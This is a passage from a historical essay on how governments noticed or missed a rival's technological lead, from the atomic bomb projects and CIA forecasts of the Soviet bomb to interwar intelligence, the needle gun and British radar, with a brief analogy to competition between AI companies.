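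Most physicists still thought a bomb would need tons of uranium. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, calculated at the University of Birmingham that about a kilogram of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough. Their estimate was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but it made the project look feasible. Their memorandum to the British government also warned that Germany might already be working on such a bomb, because the data behind their calculation had been published. They thought the only effective reply would be to have one too.

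The government asked a committee of six physicists, code-named MAUD, to check the idea. In July 1941 they reported that a bomb could be built in two or three years with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium, as the historian David Holloway recounts in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Churchill decided to go ahead. American scientists received the report that summer, and Roosevelt approved further work in October.

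The best later evidence for a German lead was heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. The Germans had seized the Norwegian factory that made it and were building up a stock. Allied scientists could think of only one use for it, slowing down the neutrons in a reactor, as the physicist Jeremy Bernstein explains in The New York Review of Books. They were right about its purpose and took the stock as a sign of progress, but the Germans needed heavy water partly because of a mistake, and relying on it was holding them back. Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, had tested graphite as a cheaper alternative and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. His graphite contained impurities in amounts too small for him to notice. Szilárd had warned his American colleagues about this problem, and in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used very pure graphite to run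 the world's first reactor.

### The German decision of 1942

German officials were well informed about what a bomb could do. In February 1942 Heisenberg told a meeting in Berlin that enough uranium-235 would explode with "utterly unimaginable effect". But the army, which now expected a long war, was handing the project over to a civilian research council. In June Heisenberg and his colleagues told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that with the resources they had they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb, according to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. When Speer asked how much money they needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded they were not serious. The physicists went on trying to build a reactor, but Germany never attempted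 a full programme to make a bomb. Holloway cites an estimate that the German project employed about 1,000 people in all, while the American one employed well over 100,000 at its peak.

Some writers, including the journalist Thomas Powers, think Heisenberg knew how to make a bomb and deliberately kept Hitler from getting one. Holloway finds it more plausible that Heisenberg was not eager enough to work out what a bomb would require. Speer's decision hardly needs either explanation. The war in Europe ended 35 months after the June meeting, so a bomb that took three to five years would have come too late. Even if Speer had known everything about the American project, he probably could not have matched it in time, and Allied bombers would have attacked any factory large enough for the work. The lead that the Germans failed to notice therefore made little difference to how their war ended.

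### Alsos and Joseph Rotblat

In the autumn of 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, set up the Alsos mission to follow the Allied armies across Europe and find out what the Germans had done. Its chief scientist, the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit, knew many of the Germans personally but almost nothing about the American bomb, so he could question them without giving anything away. In November 1944 his team found Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg and learned from them that Germany had no large bomb project and had not even got a reactor to work.

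There had been signs of this earlier. Peierls later recalled going through the lecture lists in a German physics journal during the war. Most physicists were still at their usual universities teaching their usual courses, which they could hardly have done if they were building a bomb. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that there was no large German programme. But the Americans were reluctant to rely on such indirect evidence when a mistake might mean losing a city.

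The American project continued despite the Strasbourg papers. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, only because he feared a German one. He left at the end of 1944. In 1985 he wrote that once the Germans had abandoned their project, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". Hardly anyone else resigned for this reason. Rotblat thought many of his colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and that others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan.

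Belfield and Ruhl count the American project as a mistaken sprint, which it was from the middle of 1942. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable before then, when Britain, the United States and Germany were all doing research on about the same scale and none of them had decided to build factories. In the summer of 1942 Germany decided against building them. The US Army took charge of the American project that same summer and went on to spend most of the $2 billion it eventually cost.

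### What the Germans said at Farm Hall

In July 1945 the British interned ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, Hahn, Harteck and Weizsäcker, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. They had hidden microphones in its rooms. When a colleague wondered whether there were microphones, Heisenberg laughed and said he did not think the British knew "the real Gestapo methods".

On the evening of 6 August Hahn told the others that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. Heisenberg asked whether the report had mentioned uranium, and when they said no, he replied that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. He suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed his own government. Hahn told him that if the Americans had a uranium bomb, he was a second-rater. The group believed the news only after the fuller announcement at nine o'clock.

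Later that night Heisenberg tried to explain to Hahn how much uranium-235 the bomb would need. He admitted that he had never worked it out. A bomb has to split about 10²⁴ nuclei. If each fission releases two neutrons, the number of neutrons doubles at each step, and about 80 doublings are enough. Heisenberg thought that a neutron travelled about 6 centimetres between one fission and the next, each time in a random direction. After *n* random steps of length *l*, it will typically have moved about *l*√*n* from where it started, so he put the radius of the bomb at

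6 × √80 ≈ 54 centimetres.

A ball of uranium that size weighs about 13 tons, though Heisenberg said one ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out in *Bomb Apologetics* that no bomber of the war could have carried 13 tons. The reaction grows as long as more than one neutron from each fission, on average, causes another fission before escaping, and a ball about 17 centimetres across is enough for that. Heisenberg mistakenly thought that the bomb had to be big enough to hold a neutron's descendants through all 80 steps. He gave his colleagues a much better calculation a week later.

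But this error probably did not decide German policy. Hahn reminded Heisenberg that he used to say 50 kilograms, and a German army report of February 1942 had estimated 10 to 100 kilograms. Bernstein and Cassidy conclude that the Germans thought a bomb was unfeasible in wartime partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated the technical problems.

Bernstein and Cassidy also write that the Germans believed they were far ahead of the Allies. The transcripts support this best for reactors. The next morning Weizsäcker read in a newspaper that the Allies could not yet control atomic energy. He inferred that they had no reactor and would therefore still find German work on one valuable. By then Fermi's reactor was more than two and a half years old, and the German one had never sustained a chain reaction.

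On the bomb itself, the Germans were less consistent. Weizsäcker had known since 1940 that an acquaintance was separating isotopes for General Electric, and took this as a sign that the Americans were working on the problem. Heisenberg recalled one night that about a year earlier an official had asked him about a rumoured American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered "No" with complete conviction. The next day he recalled telling an SS officer in July 1944 that it was absolutely possible for the Americans to make a bomb. The prisoners had just learned of their failure, so their memories of what they had believed a year before may not be reliable. Max von Laue, one of the ten, later said that the others, led by Weizsäcker, settled on the story that they had not wanted to build a bomb at all.

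The first reactions at dinner are the best evidence, because they came before anyone had time to prepare a story. The Germans had been working on uranium for six years and knew how hard its isotopes were to separate. They had not managed it themselves, so they found it hard to believe that anyone else had.

### The papers that stopped appearing

Soviet physicists were better placed to judge the bomb than Soviet officials. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that it would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the MAUD committee's figure. They started from a paper Peierls had published before he and Frisch wrote their secret memorandum. Germany invaded in June, before they could publish, and nuclear research stopped. Igor Kurchatov, the leading nuclear physicist in Leningrad, went to the Black Sea to protect warships from magnetic mines.

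Georgy Flerov, a former student of Kurchatov's, was training as an air force engineer when he noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American, British and German journals. He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb. He wrote to several scientists and officials, who mostly ignored him, and in 1942 to Stalin. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he warned that when the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, does not think the letter was decisive, and adds that the intelligence officer Leonid Kvasnikov had also noticed the missing papers and told his agents abroad to find out why.

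Silence in the journals was good evidence in this case because British and American physicists had published so much before. But Soviet physicists had also stopped publishing on fission, because they had stopped working on it. Rivals could not tell from journals alone why physicists had stopped publishing, though lecture lists and agents could help. An AI company that does not release its best model leaves its rivals with a similar problem.

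### Spies whom Moscow did not believe

The Soviet government already had much better evidence than Flerov's. In September 1941 an agent in London reported that a British committee thought a bomb was possible within two years, and by October the committee's MAUD report was in Moscow. Holloway says its source was John Cairncross, one of five Soviet spies recruited at Cambridge. The government did nothing with the report for almost a year.

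One reason was that German troops were approaching the city, and a weapon that might be ready in three years was less urgent. The other was that Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the information from his Cambridge spies was too good and suspected a trap. Shamberg writes that Stalin also dismissed the first reports, believing they were an attempt to make him waste scarce resources. A physicist could have judged the report on its merits, but secrecy kept it from Kurchatov until the autumn of 1942. As soon as officials showed it to him, he reported that the bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the government had consulted scientists earlier that year without telling them what its spies had found.

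News of German work seems to have persuaded Stalin to act, so he too was responding partly to a German bomb project that hardly existed. On 28 September 1942 he signed an order telling the Academy of Sciences to resume research and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The small scale of the work that followed suggests that Soviet leaders had not yet clearly identified the bomb as a long-term priority, although *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) says they had. By the paper's own figures, Kurchatov began with 20 kilograms of uranium and two lathes, and in 1944 his laboratory had only about 100 people, including support staff.

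Soviet spies meanwhile continued to supply information. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb. In September 1944 Kurchatov read 3,000 pages of new material and wrote to Beria that the Americans and British had assembled an unprecedented concentration of scientists and engineers. He said the Soviet effort remained "completely unsatisfactory" and that other organisations were neglecting their part of the work because they did not see why it mattered. Beria took over the project that December. Yet in May 1945, two months before the first American test, he and Kurchatov asked Stalin for only 400 more people for the laboratory.

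Stalin responded to Hiroshima within two weeks. On 20 August 1945 he put Beria in charge of a special committee with authority over every ministry the bomb project needed. The Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, but in January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

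The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 ended any suspicion Stalin had that the bomb was a trick, and showed him what it did to a city and to the balance of power. It taught him no new physics, and his spies had already told him about the test in July. He learned from an attack on another country, much as the Japanese shogunate had learned from China's defeat in 1842, but unlike the shogunate he could order his whole country to respond.

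### "The most probable date"

The Americans now had to guess when the Soviet Union would catch up. At Farm Hall, Weizsäcker and a colleague thought the Soviets would need at least ten years. American intelligence was more accurate at first. In October 1946 the CIA's analysts expected a Soviet bomb "at some time between 1950 and 1953", according to the declassified estimate quoted in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

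After further study, American intelligence analysts became less accurate in estimating when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In December 1947 they thought it "doubtful that the Russians can produce a bomb before 1953" and almost certain that they would not do so before 1951. In July 1948 they allowed that mid-1950 was possible but gave mid-1953 as "the most probable date". They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

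The error came mainly from assumptions about uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys showed hardly any good ore in the Soviet Union, and Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. The argument from scarcity had been sensible that summer, when Soviet leaders themselves did not know where they would find enough uranium. But Soviet scientists had already found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved them a year in building their first reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. When ore is valuable enough, people search places that earlier surveys ignored and mine poor deposits that nobody wanted before.

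The CIA had a chance to correct the mistake. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, reported that his factory was distilling very pure calcium, which chemists could use to extract uranium metal from ore. The factory was soon sending 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Shipping papers confirmed that some of it went to a uranium plant near Moscow. The CIA's analysts calculated that this much calcium would fit a programme with two large reactors making plutonium. They then reasoned that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium for such a programme, so the Soviet effort must be going badly.

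Steury also blames the analysts for basing their timetable on the American project. The Soviet Union did not have to repeat every step the Americans had taken. It had Fuchs's reports and the official history of the Manhattan Project, which the US government published in August 1945 and which described the main methods of making the explosive. Above all, it knew that a bomb would work, so Stalin could pay for enormous factories without worrying that the idea would fail. In 1950 the CIA's analysts still did not think that Soviet spies had learned anything useful from the Manhattan Project.

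The Air Force discovered the Soviet test with weather planes, which it had been flying since the spring of 1949 with paper filters to catch radioactive dust. On 3 September one of them picked up some on a flight from Japan to Alaska. The system had raised 111 alarms before, all with natural causes. On 9 September the CIA's director told President Truman about "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, in a report that Foreign Policy later published. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, writes that on 20 September CIA analysts who had little contact with the agency's scientific side issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September.

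The director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that he had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date his agency had thought possible. The committee's chairman then read out the date the agency had considered most probable, which was nearly four years off.

### Why four years was not enough

The result of the timing condition for the Soviet Union depends on when the American lead began. If it began with the first test in July 1945, Stalin's recognition lag was about five weeks and his response time was four years. If it began with Fermi's reactor in December 1942, and Stalin's small project of that year does not count as recognition, the lag was 32 months, and recognition and response together took almost seven years.

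Stalin's doubts probably delayed the Soviet bomb less than this suggests. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, four years after Fermi's, and needed about 45 tons of uranium. Even if Stalin had believed his spies from the start, Kurchatov could not have found that much during the war, although prospectors could have begun looking earlier. The Americans took 31 months to get from their first reactor to their first bomb, and the Soviet Union took 32. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, while Kovalchuk and her colleagues put it at about a year. Spying therefore did more to speed up the Soviet response than to help the Soviet Union recognise the race.

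Four years was soon enough because nothing decided the race before 1949. To make its lead permanent, the United States would have had to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before the Soviet bomb was ready. In mid-1947 it had only about a dozen bombs, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American voters also wanted their soldiers home. On the night of Hiroshima, Weizsäcker said that good imperialists would attack Stalin the next day, but he predicted that the Americans and British would use the bomb only as a political weapon. The American lead did not by itself slow the Soviet programme, because building more bombs in New Mexico did not interfere with Kurchatov's reactors.

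The CIA's error may have helped the Soviet Union, because Americans who expected to keep their monopoly until 1953 felt less pressure to use it or extend it. Soviet leaders kept their test secret so that the United States would not speed up its own weapons programme, but they did not know that American planes could detect the test. Within seven months of Truman's announcement of the test, American officials had drafted NSC 68, a plan for a massive increase in military spending.

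## How often observers miss a rival's lead, and why

American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, in 1949. Eight years after that, during the missile gap scare, they forecast hundreds of missiles that the Soviet Union had not built. Someone who knew only one of these cases would conclude either that governments notice a rival's progress too late or that they panic. Finding out which mistake is more common would require a list of contests chosen without regard to how they ended, and nobody has one.

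### What famous cases can prove

People usually remember a technological contest because somebody lost it or panicked over it. Suppose governments recognised 80 of 100 such contests in time and missed 20, and historians wrote about 15 of the misses but only 4 of the successes. A careful reader of those histories would conclude that governments miss about four contests in five, when the true figure was one in five.

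When Belfield posted his essay on mistaken sprints online, a reader objected that both of its main stories, the atomic bomb and the missile gap, are about people who overestimated a rival. The reader wanted a survey of all the relevant cases. The essay did mention underestimates, such as American estimates of when the Soviet Union would build its first bomb, but only briefly, and they did not affect its advice.

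Belfield agreed that two stories, taken mostly from two books, could not establish a general pattern. He had not tried to find out which mistake was more common, though he hoped somebody would. He wanted machine learning researchers to remember two vivid examples and check that a race was really under way before they joined it. This is a fair defence of a cautionary tale, but a government cannot learn from it how cautious to be, since somebody could write an equally vivid essay about the Qing court and give the opposite advice.

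Even a well-chosen case can mislead, because everybody who studies it knows how it ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about one in three. Fischhoff told another group that the British had won and asked them to answer as if they did not know, and they put the chance at more than one in two.

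Roberta Wohlstetter argued in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor that the warnings of a Japanese attack look obvious only after one sets aside the many reports that pointed elsewhere. On a smaller scale, the filters on the American planes that detected the Soviet bomb test had raised many false alarms before the real one.

### Nine cases between the wars

One partial remedy is to pick an intelligence service, rather than a famous surprise, and check how well it followed several developments over a fixed period. Thomas Mahnken, a professor of strategy at the US Naval War College, came close to this in *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002). He searched the archives for what American army and navy intelligence had known about nine military innovations in Japan, Germany and Britain between 1918 and 1941.

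The results were mixed, according to Forest (2003), in *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years*, a review of the book. American intelligence did well on German tanks. The Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany from having tanks, so the German army began its research in secret, and for years the Americans had only fragments of information. But by the time war broke out in 1939, their attachés, the officers posted to embassies, accurately understood how Germany meant to use tanks. What they learned from the German and British armies helped shape America's tank forces.

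The Americans did worse on German air doctrine, had little success with Germany's ballistic and cruise missiles, and did worst on the Japanese cases. In some of the nine cases they missed a development altogether, and in others they collected accurate information without seeing why it mattered.

This verdict was kinder than those of earlier writers. *Role of US Army*, an article on the CIA's website, finds no evidence that attachés' reports influenced American weapons or strategic plans before the war. It does credit them with accuracy about things they could count or measure, such as the number of men in a motorised regiment. They were much worse at reporting on politics. In 1934 the attaché in Berlin reported that Germany was about to restore its monarchy under Erich Ludendorff, a First World War general.

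Mahnken's best counterexample is the landing craft. In 1937 Victor Krulak, a US Marine lieutenant, watched Japanese troops land near Shanghai from boats with bow ramps, which let the troops run straight onto the beach. He photographed the boats and sent a report to Washington. He later recalled finding the report two years afterwards with a note dismissing its author as some nut in China. The design reached American boatbuilders anyway, and the ramp became standard on the craft that landed troops in Normandy and the Pacific.

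Mahnken found three patterns in the nine cases. One is that intelligence agencies tend to track existing weapons instead of searching for new kinds. For example, an officer assigned to count German guns and aircraft had no particular reason to ask about the research station on the Baltic coast where Germany was developing rockets.

Agencies also give more weight to weapons that have been proven in war. The tank had shown its value by 1918, and the Japanese used their landing craft in battle in front of foreign observers. But no navy had yet fought a battle with aircraft carriers, so the Americans had little evidence of how dangerous Japan's carriers might be.

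Finally, officers see best what their own services are already exploring. The US Army was arguing about tanks, so its attachés knew which questions to ask about German ones. But the Army had no programme for long-range rockets, and the country's leading rocket engineer, Robert Goddard, was working in New Mexico with private money.

Nine cases are too few to separate these overlapping patterns. The landing craft had been used successfully in war, and the US Marines were also preparing to land on islands, so either fact could explain why the Americans eventually paid attention.

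All nine of Mahnken's cases were real innovations, so his study can show how American intelligence missed innovations, but not how often it saw ones that did not exist. False alarms also occurred in those years. The American attaché in Berlin arranged for the aviator Charles Lindbergh to tour German airfields and factories. In September 1938 Lindbergh advised the American ambassador in London that Germany had more air power than the rest of Europe combined and could destroy London if it wished. That same month the German general responsible for planning an air war against Britain reported that he lacked the means to win one.

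### Japanese aircraft and the oxygen torpedo

American reports on Japanese aircraft show how a correct belief can become outdated. In the 1920s the naval attaché in Tokyo could learn about Japanese naval aviation by writing to the Navy Ministry. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis based on the attachés' reports, describes how the attaché once asked for the number of reserve airmen. The ministry replied that it was "difficult to express it in figures", and at a meeting a slightly embarrassed officer explained that there were none. Americans also toured the aircraft factories and talked to the designers. They concluded that Japan was copying foreign aircraft, which was largely true at the time.

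Pyke (2017) explains that Japanese designers were adapting foreign aircraft to their own needs by 1930 and no longer depended on foreign designs by 1937. During those years the Japanese services closed their air stations to visitors and began to treat foreign experts as spies. American observers therefore lost access just as Japanese aviation was changing, and they went on reporting what they had last seen.

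When good evidence did get out, observers interpreted it to fit their belief that the Japanese copied foreign aircraft. The G3M, a long-range bomber that entered service in 1936, was a Japanese design, but one American report called it a copy of a German Junkers, and another called it a Heinkel with parts from a Junkers. Pyke points out that the observers disagreed about which aircraft the Japanese had copied but never doubted that they had copied one.

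The Americans also misunderstood a captured Japanese bomber pilot, who said that his navy's new Zero fighter was meant to dive on an enemy and climb away again without much aerobatics. He was describing Japanese tactics, but they thought he meant that the Zero could not turn well. It was in fact one of the most agile fighters in the world.

Older histories, above all John Dower's *War without Mercy* (1986), blame racism for such mistakes. Pyke thinks secrecy was the main cause. Of the hundreds of classified reports he read, perhaps a dozen contained anything he would call racist. He also asks why a report from 1924 was more accurate than one from 1940 if prejudice explains the errors. The answer may be that prejudice did little harm as long as officers could check their opinions by visiting factories. Secrecy forced them to guess after 1937, but it doesn't explain why their guesses were so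 low.

The Americans had learned the secret before they made their worst mistake, so secrecy doesn't explain that one either. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) reports that in 1940 an informant told the American naval attaché in Tokyo about a new Japanese torpedo, the Type 93. Most torpedoes carried compressed air to burn their fuel. About four-fifths of air is nitrogen, which does not help the fuel burn and leaves a trail of bubbles. The Type 93 carried compressed oxygen instead, so it could burn much more fuel and left very little wake. It could travel 22 nautical miles at 35 knots, or 12 at 50 knots, while American ships usually fired their torpedoes from within 5 nautical miles.

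The Office of Naval Intelligence thought the source impeccable and passed the report to the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the navy's torpedoes. The bureau dismissed the report because its experts did not believe that Japan could have a better torpedo than theirs and considered compressed oxygen too dangerous. The American and British navies had both experimented with it and essentially given up. Japanese engineers also had accidental explosions, but they kept working from the early 1920s until they solved the problem in 1935. This fits Mahnken's finding that services have trouble seeing the value of something they have rejected.

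The bureau was also wrong about its own torpedoes, so the experts who dismissed the report were comparing the Type 93 with an American torpedo that did not work as designed. To save money, the bureau had never fired a production model at a real target before the war. The submarine version ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic detonator often went off early, and its contact detonator often failed after a perfect hit. Each fault hid the next, so the navy took nearly two years of the war to find them.

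The Type 93 torpedo sank seven American cruisers and nine destroyers and killed more than 3,100 American sailors. It hit many of the ships at distances their captains had thought safe. American crews learned what it could do only after the navy recovered intact torpedoes in 1943.

This case comes close to counting against the view that recognition seldom matters. The United States could have responded if it had believed its own informant. Captains who knew the Japanese torpedo's range could have changed their tactics within weeks, even without an oxygen torpedo of their own. But although the mistake led to the loss of ships and lives, the United States still won the war.

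American intelligence correctly judged throughout that Japan would lose a long war. Its officers reported that Japan was short of machine tools, skilled workers and reserve pilots, and so could not replace its losses for long. Pyke illustrates this with the J2M, a Japanese fighter that first flew nearly three months before the American Hellcat. By the time Japan had delivered 14 J2Ms, American factories were producing Hellcats in large numbers. Pyke also cites the historian Douglas Ford, who thinks that officers' confidence that Japan would lose a long war contributed to their mistakes about its weapons, because it made the Japanese navy easier to dismiss.

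### The needle gun

Austria could learn about the needle gun, the Prussian rifle that helped defeat it in 1866, without spies. The Prussian army had adopted the gun in 1841 and used it against revolutionaries in 1848 and 1849. A soldier loaded it at the rear of the barrel, and a long needle pierced the paper cartridge to fire it. He could shoot about five times a minute, lying down if he had to. An Austrian soldier had to load his rifle from the front of the barrel, usually standing up, and could fire about twice a minute.

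Austrian officers preferred their own rifle partly because the Prussian needle gun leaked gas when it fired, which gave it a much shorter range. The officers also worried that men who could shoot quickly would waste their ammunition. And they thought the most recent war had shown that a bayonet charge could beat rifle fire. In 1859 the French had defeated them in Italy by charging before Austrian fire could stop them, so Austria trained its infantry to charge too.

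The Austrians had one more chance to change their minds in 1864, when they fought beside Prussia against Denmark. At Lundby that July, a Danish company charged Prussian infantry and lost about half its men, while three Prussians were wounded. But the Austrians drew their conclusions from their own battles in Denmark, which they had won with the bayonet.

Two years later the Austrians charged the Prussian needle gun themselves. Austria won the battle at Trautenau but lost about 4,800 men, compared with Prussia's 1,300. Six days later, on 3 July 1866, it was defeated at the Battle of Königgrätz and no longer had any say in how Germany would unite.

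In 1867, Austria began converting its old rifles to load from the rear. If that is a fair measure of how quickly it could respond, Austria could have ignored the needle gun for more than twenty years, decided to match it after Lundby, and still had many rear-loading rifles by 1866.

Better rifles would have saved many Austrian lives, but Austria might still have lost the war. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian general staff, had five railway lines to bring his troops to the border, while the Austrians depended mainly on one. The Austrian commander, Ludwig von Benedek, also missed his chance to attack the Prussian armies before they joined up.

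France responded within weeks by adopting the Chassepot in August 1866. This rifle had a rubber seal that reduced gas leakage and gave it about twice the needle gun's range. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, the French had about a million Chassepots. At Saint-Privat that August, French infantry killed or wounded some 8,000 men of the Prussian Guard, most of them within about twenty minutes.

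But the Prussians had also learned from 1866. Austrian artillery had outclassed theirs, so they re-equipped with Krupp steel guns that loaded from the rear, and trained their gunners to mass them well forward. The French still had bronze guns that loaded from the front. The Prussian general staff had also planned the railway timetables in detail, and it moved more than 400,000 men to the frontier in about eighteen days. Meanwhile, French reservists were crossing the country to collect their equipment before joining their regiments. At Sedan on 1 September, German guns on the surrounding hills bombarded a trapped French army, and Napoleon III surrendered the next day.

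Baron Stoffel, France's military attaché in Berlin from 1866, repeatedly warned Paris that Prussia's great advantages were its general staff and its system of compulsory service. A government cannot buy a general staff and take it apart, as it can a foreign rifle. Some people in Paris understood the danger. The war minister, Marshal Niel, tried to build up a large trained reserve in 1868, but the legislature weakened his plan and gave it little money.

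### An airship off the British coast

In the summer of 1939 the German air force, the Luftwaffe, searched for British radar and did not find it. Britain had been investing in radar since 1935. As Cortes explains in a paper for the Hoover Institution, it had combined radar with a central command system for directing fighters, and the whole system was working by the time war began that September. The radar stations along the coast had masts more than 100 metres high, clearly visible from the sea.

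General Wolfgang Martini, the head of the Luftwaffe's signals service, suspected that the tall masts on the British coast were for radar. He had engineers fit radio receivers to an airship, LZ 130 Graf Zeppelin, and sent it along the coast. Its longest flight, from 2 to 4 August 1939, took it as far north as Shetland. British radar operators followed it on their screens, but the men on board found no sign of British radar.

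The reason was partly technical. A radar station sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. To send them in a narrow beam, it needs an aerial several times as wide as the waves are long. If the waves have length λ and the aerial has width *D*, the width of the beam in radians is roughly

λ / *D*.

German engineers wanted narrow beams, so they used short waves. Their early-warning radar, Freya, used waves of about 2.4 metres, which would give a beam about 14 degrees wide from an aerial 10 metres across. The British were in a hurry and built their stations around transmitters that worked at about 12 metres. At that wavelength, an equally narrow beam would have required an aerial 50 metres across, so they flooded the whole sky in front of each station with radio waves instead. German engineers would not have designed radar this way, so they did not expect to find it at such long wavelengths.

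Accounts differ about what happened on board. According to one, the crew heard the British pulses but took them for interference from power lines, because the stations sent 25 pulses a second in step with the national grid's alternating current. Others blame faulty receivers. Ernst Breuning, a physicist who took part in the flights, later blamed Martini's own service, which he said was transmitting strong pulses to study how radio waves travelled and drowning out the wavelengths the British were using. Breuning said he had asked Martini to stop the transmissions, but Martini had not. Breuning had an obvious interest in blaming somebody else, but if he was right, the Germans failed more through poor coordination than through wrong expectations.

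The case does not fit Mahnken's last pattern very well. Germany had excellent radar of its own, so its experts should have been good at recognising Britain's. Their experience probably made them suspicious of the masts, but it also gave them a fixed idea of what radar should look like.

By the summer of 1940 the Luftwaffe knew that the British had radar, and on 12 August it bombed several of the stations. Three days later Hermann Göring, its commander, doubted there was any point in continuing the attacks, since they seemed to have put none of the stations out of action. He did not understand how much the British control rooms depended on radar.

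### Why sensible people explain evidence away

The political scientist Robert Jervis offered a general explanation for such mistakes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People interpret new evidence in the light of what they already believe. Jervis thinks they have to, because most reports about a rival are ambiguous and many are false. A minister who changed his mind with every report could not have a policy. Scientists also rely on their existing beliefs when they get an odd result and suspect the equipment.

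Someone who rejected a true report was not necessarily closed-minded. Jervis doubts that people who turn out to be right have usually weighed the evidence more carefully than those who turn out to be wrong. Many of those who were right just started with a belief that happened to fit the facts.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows both why this is reasonable and how it goes wrong:

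new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a report would be if a belief were true than if it were false. Suppose an American officer in 1938 thought there was a 5 percent chance that Japan could design first-class aircraft, which means odds of 1 to 19. He then read a report that was three times as likely to appear if Japan could design them than if it could not. The odds would rise to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent, so he would be right to remain doubtful. But after four such independent reports, the odds would be 81 to 19, or 81 percent, and he should be fairly sure that Japan could. If he explained away each report and returned to 5 percent before reading the next, he would never get above 14 percent.

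Jervis made a similar, non-mathematical argument that people find it easier to keep a mistaken belief when the evidence against it arrives gradually than when it arrives all at once. This may be why Hiroshima convinced Stalin when four years of spies' reports had not. Jervis also argued that people learn too much from dramatic events they have lived through, such as the last war, and pay too little attention to what has changed since. The Austrian bayonet charges of 1866 are an example.

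The same habits can lead observers to see a race that doesn't exist, as when US Air Force officers took empty fields as proof that the Soviets were hiding missiles. Jervis's account therefore predicts that observers will be slow to change their minds, but not whether they will overestimate or underestimate a rival, which depends on what they believed at the start.

Whether observers miss a rival's lead may also depend on their previous mistake. American analysts underestimated Soviet progress on the bomb in the late 1940s, overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s, and underestimated Soviet missiles in the 1960s. Each later error may have been an overcorrection for the one before. Three errors are too few to prove this, and the Air Force had its own reasons for favouring high estimates.

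### The cases side by side

| Contest | Was there a race or a lead? | Who recognised it, and when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Qing China, to 1842 | A British lead | The emperor saw a threat in 1793; the government acted on the lead only in the 1860s | Defeats by Western powers, then by Japan in 1895 |
| Western powers and Tokugawa Japan | A Western lead | The shogunate, by 1842, from Dutch reports | Little rearmament, but ports opened without a war |
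| Prussian and Austrian rifles, 1841–66 | A Prussian lead | Austrian officers knew the rifle but discounted it until 1866 | Austria lost its place in Germany |
| France and Prussia, 1866–70 | A real race | France saw the rifle at once; its attaché saw the rest | France had the better rifle and lost the war |
| British industry, 1867–1914 | Rivals were overtaking Britain | Playfair in 1867; ministers still disagreed in 1903 | Britain lost first place but found allies |
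| Synthetic dyes, to 1914 | A German lead | British manufacturers, decades before the war | A wartime shortage, then recovery |
| British and German battleships | A real race | Germany at once; the British government by 1909 | Britain stayed ahead |
| British and American battleships before 1914 | No race | Nobody seems to have believed in one | No crisis |
| Japanese aircraft and torpedoes, 1930–43 | Rough parity in aircraft, a Japanese lead in torpedoes | The US Navy, between 1941 and 1943 | Heavy early losses, then an American victory |
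| British radar, 1939–40 | A British lead in air defence | The Luftwaffe, only partly, in 1940 | Britain won the air battle |
| The feared German bomb | A race until mid-1942 | Refugee physicists in 1939 | The United States built the bomb alone |
| The American bomb, seen from Germany | An American lead | The German physicists, in August 1945 | Probably no effect on the war |
| The American bomb, seen from Moscow | An American lead | Soviet spies in 1941; Stalin fully in August 1945 | A Soviet bomb in 1949 |
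| The Soviet bomb, seen from Washington | A Soviet effort to catch up | American analysts expected it, but about four years late | Plans for a large American build-up |
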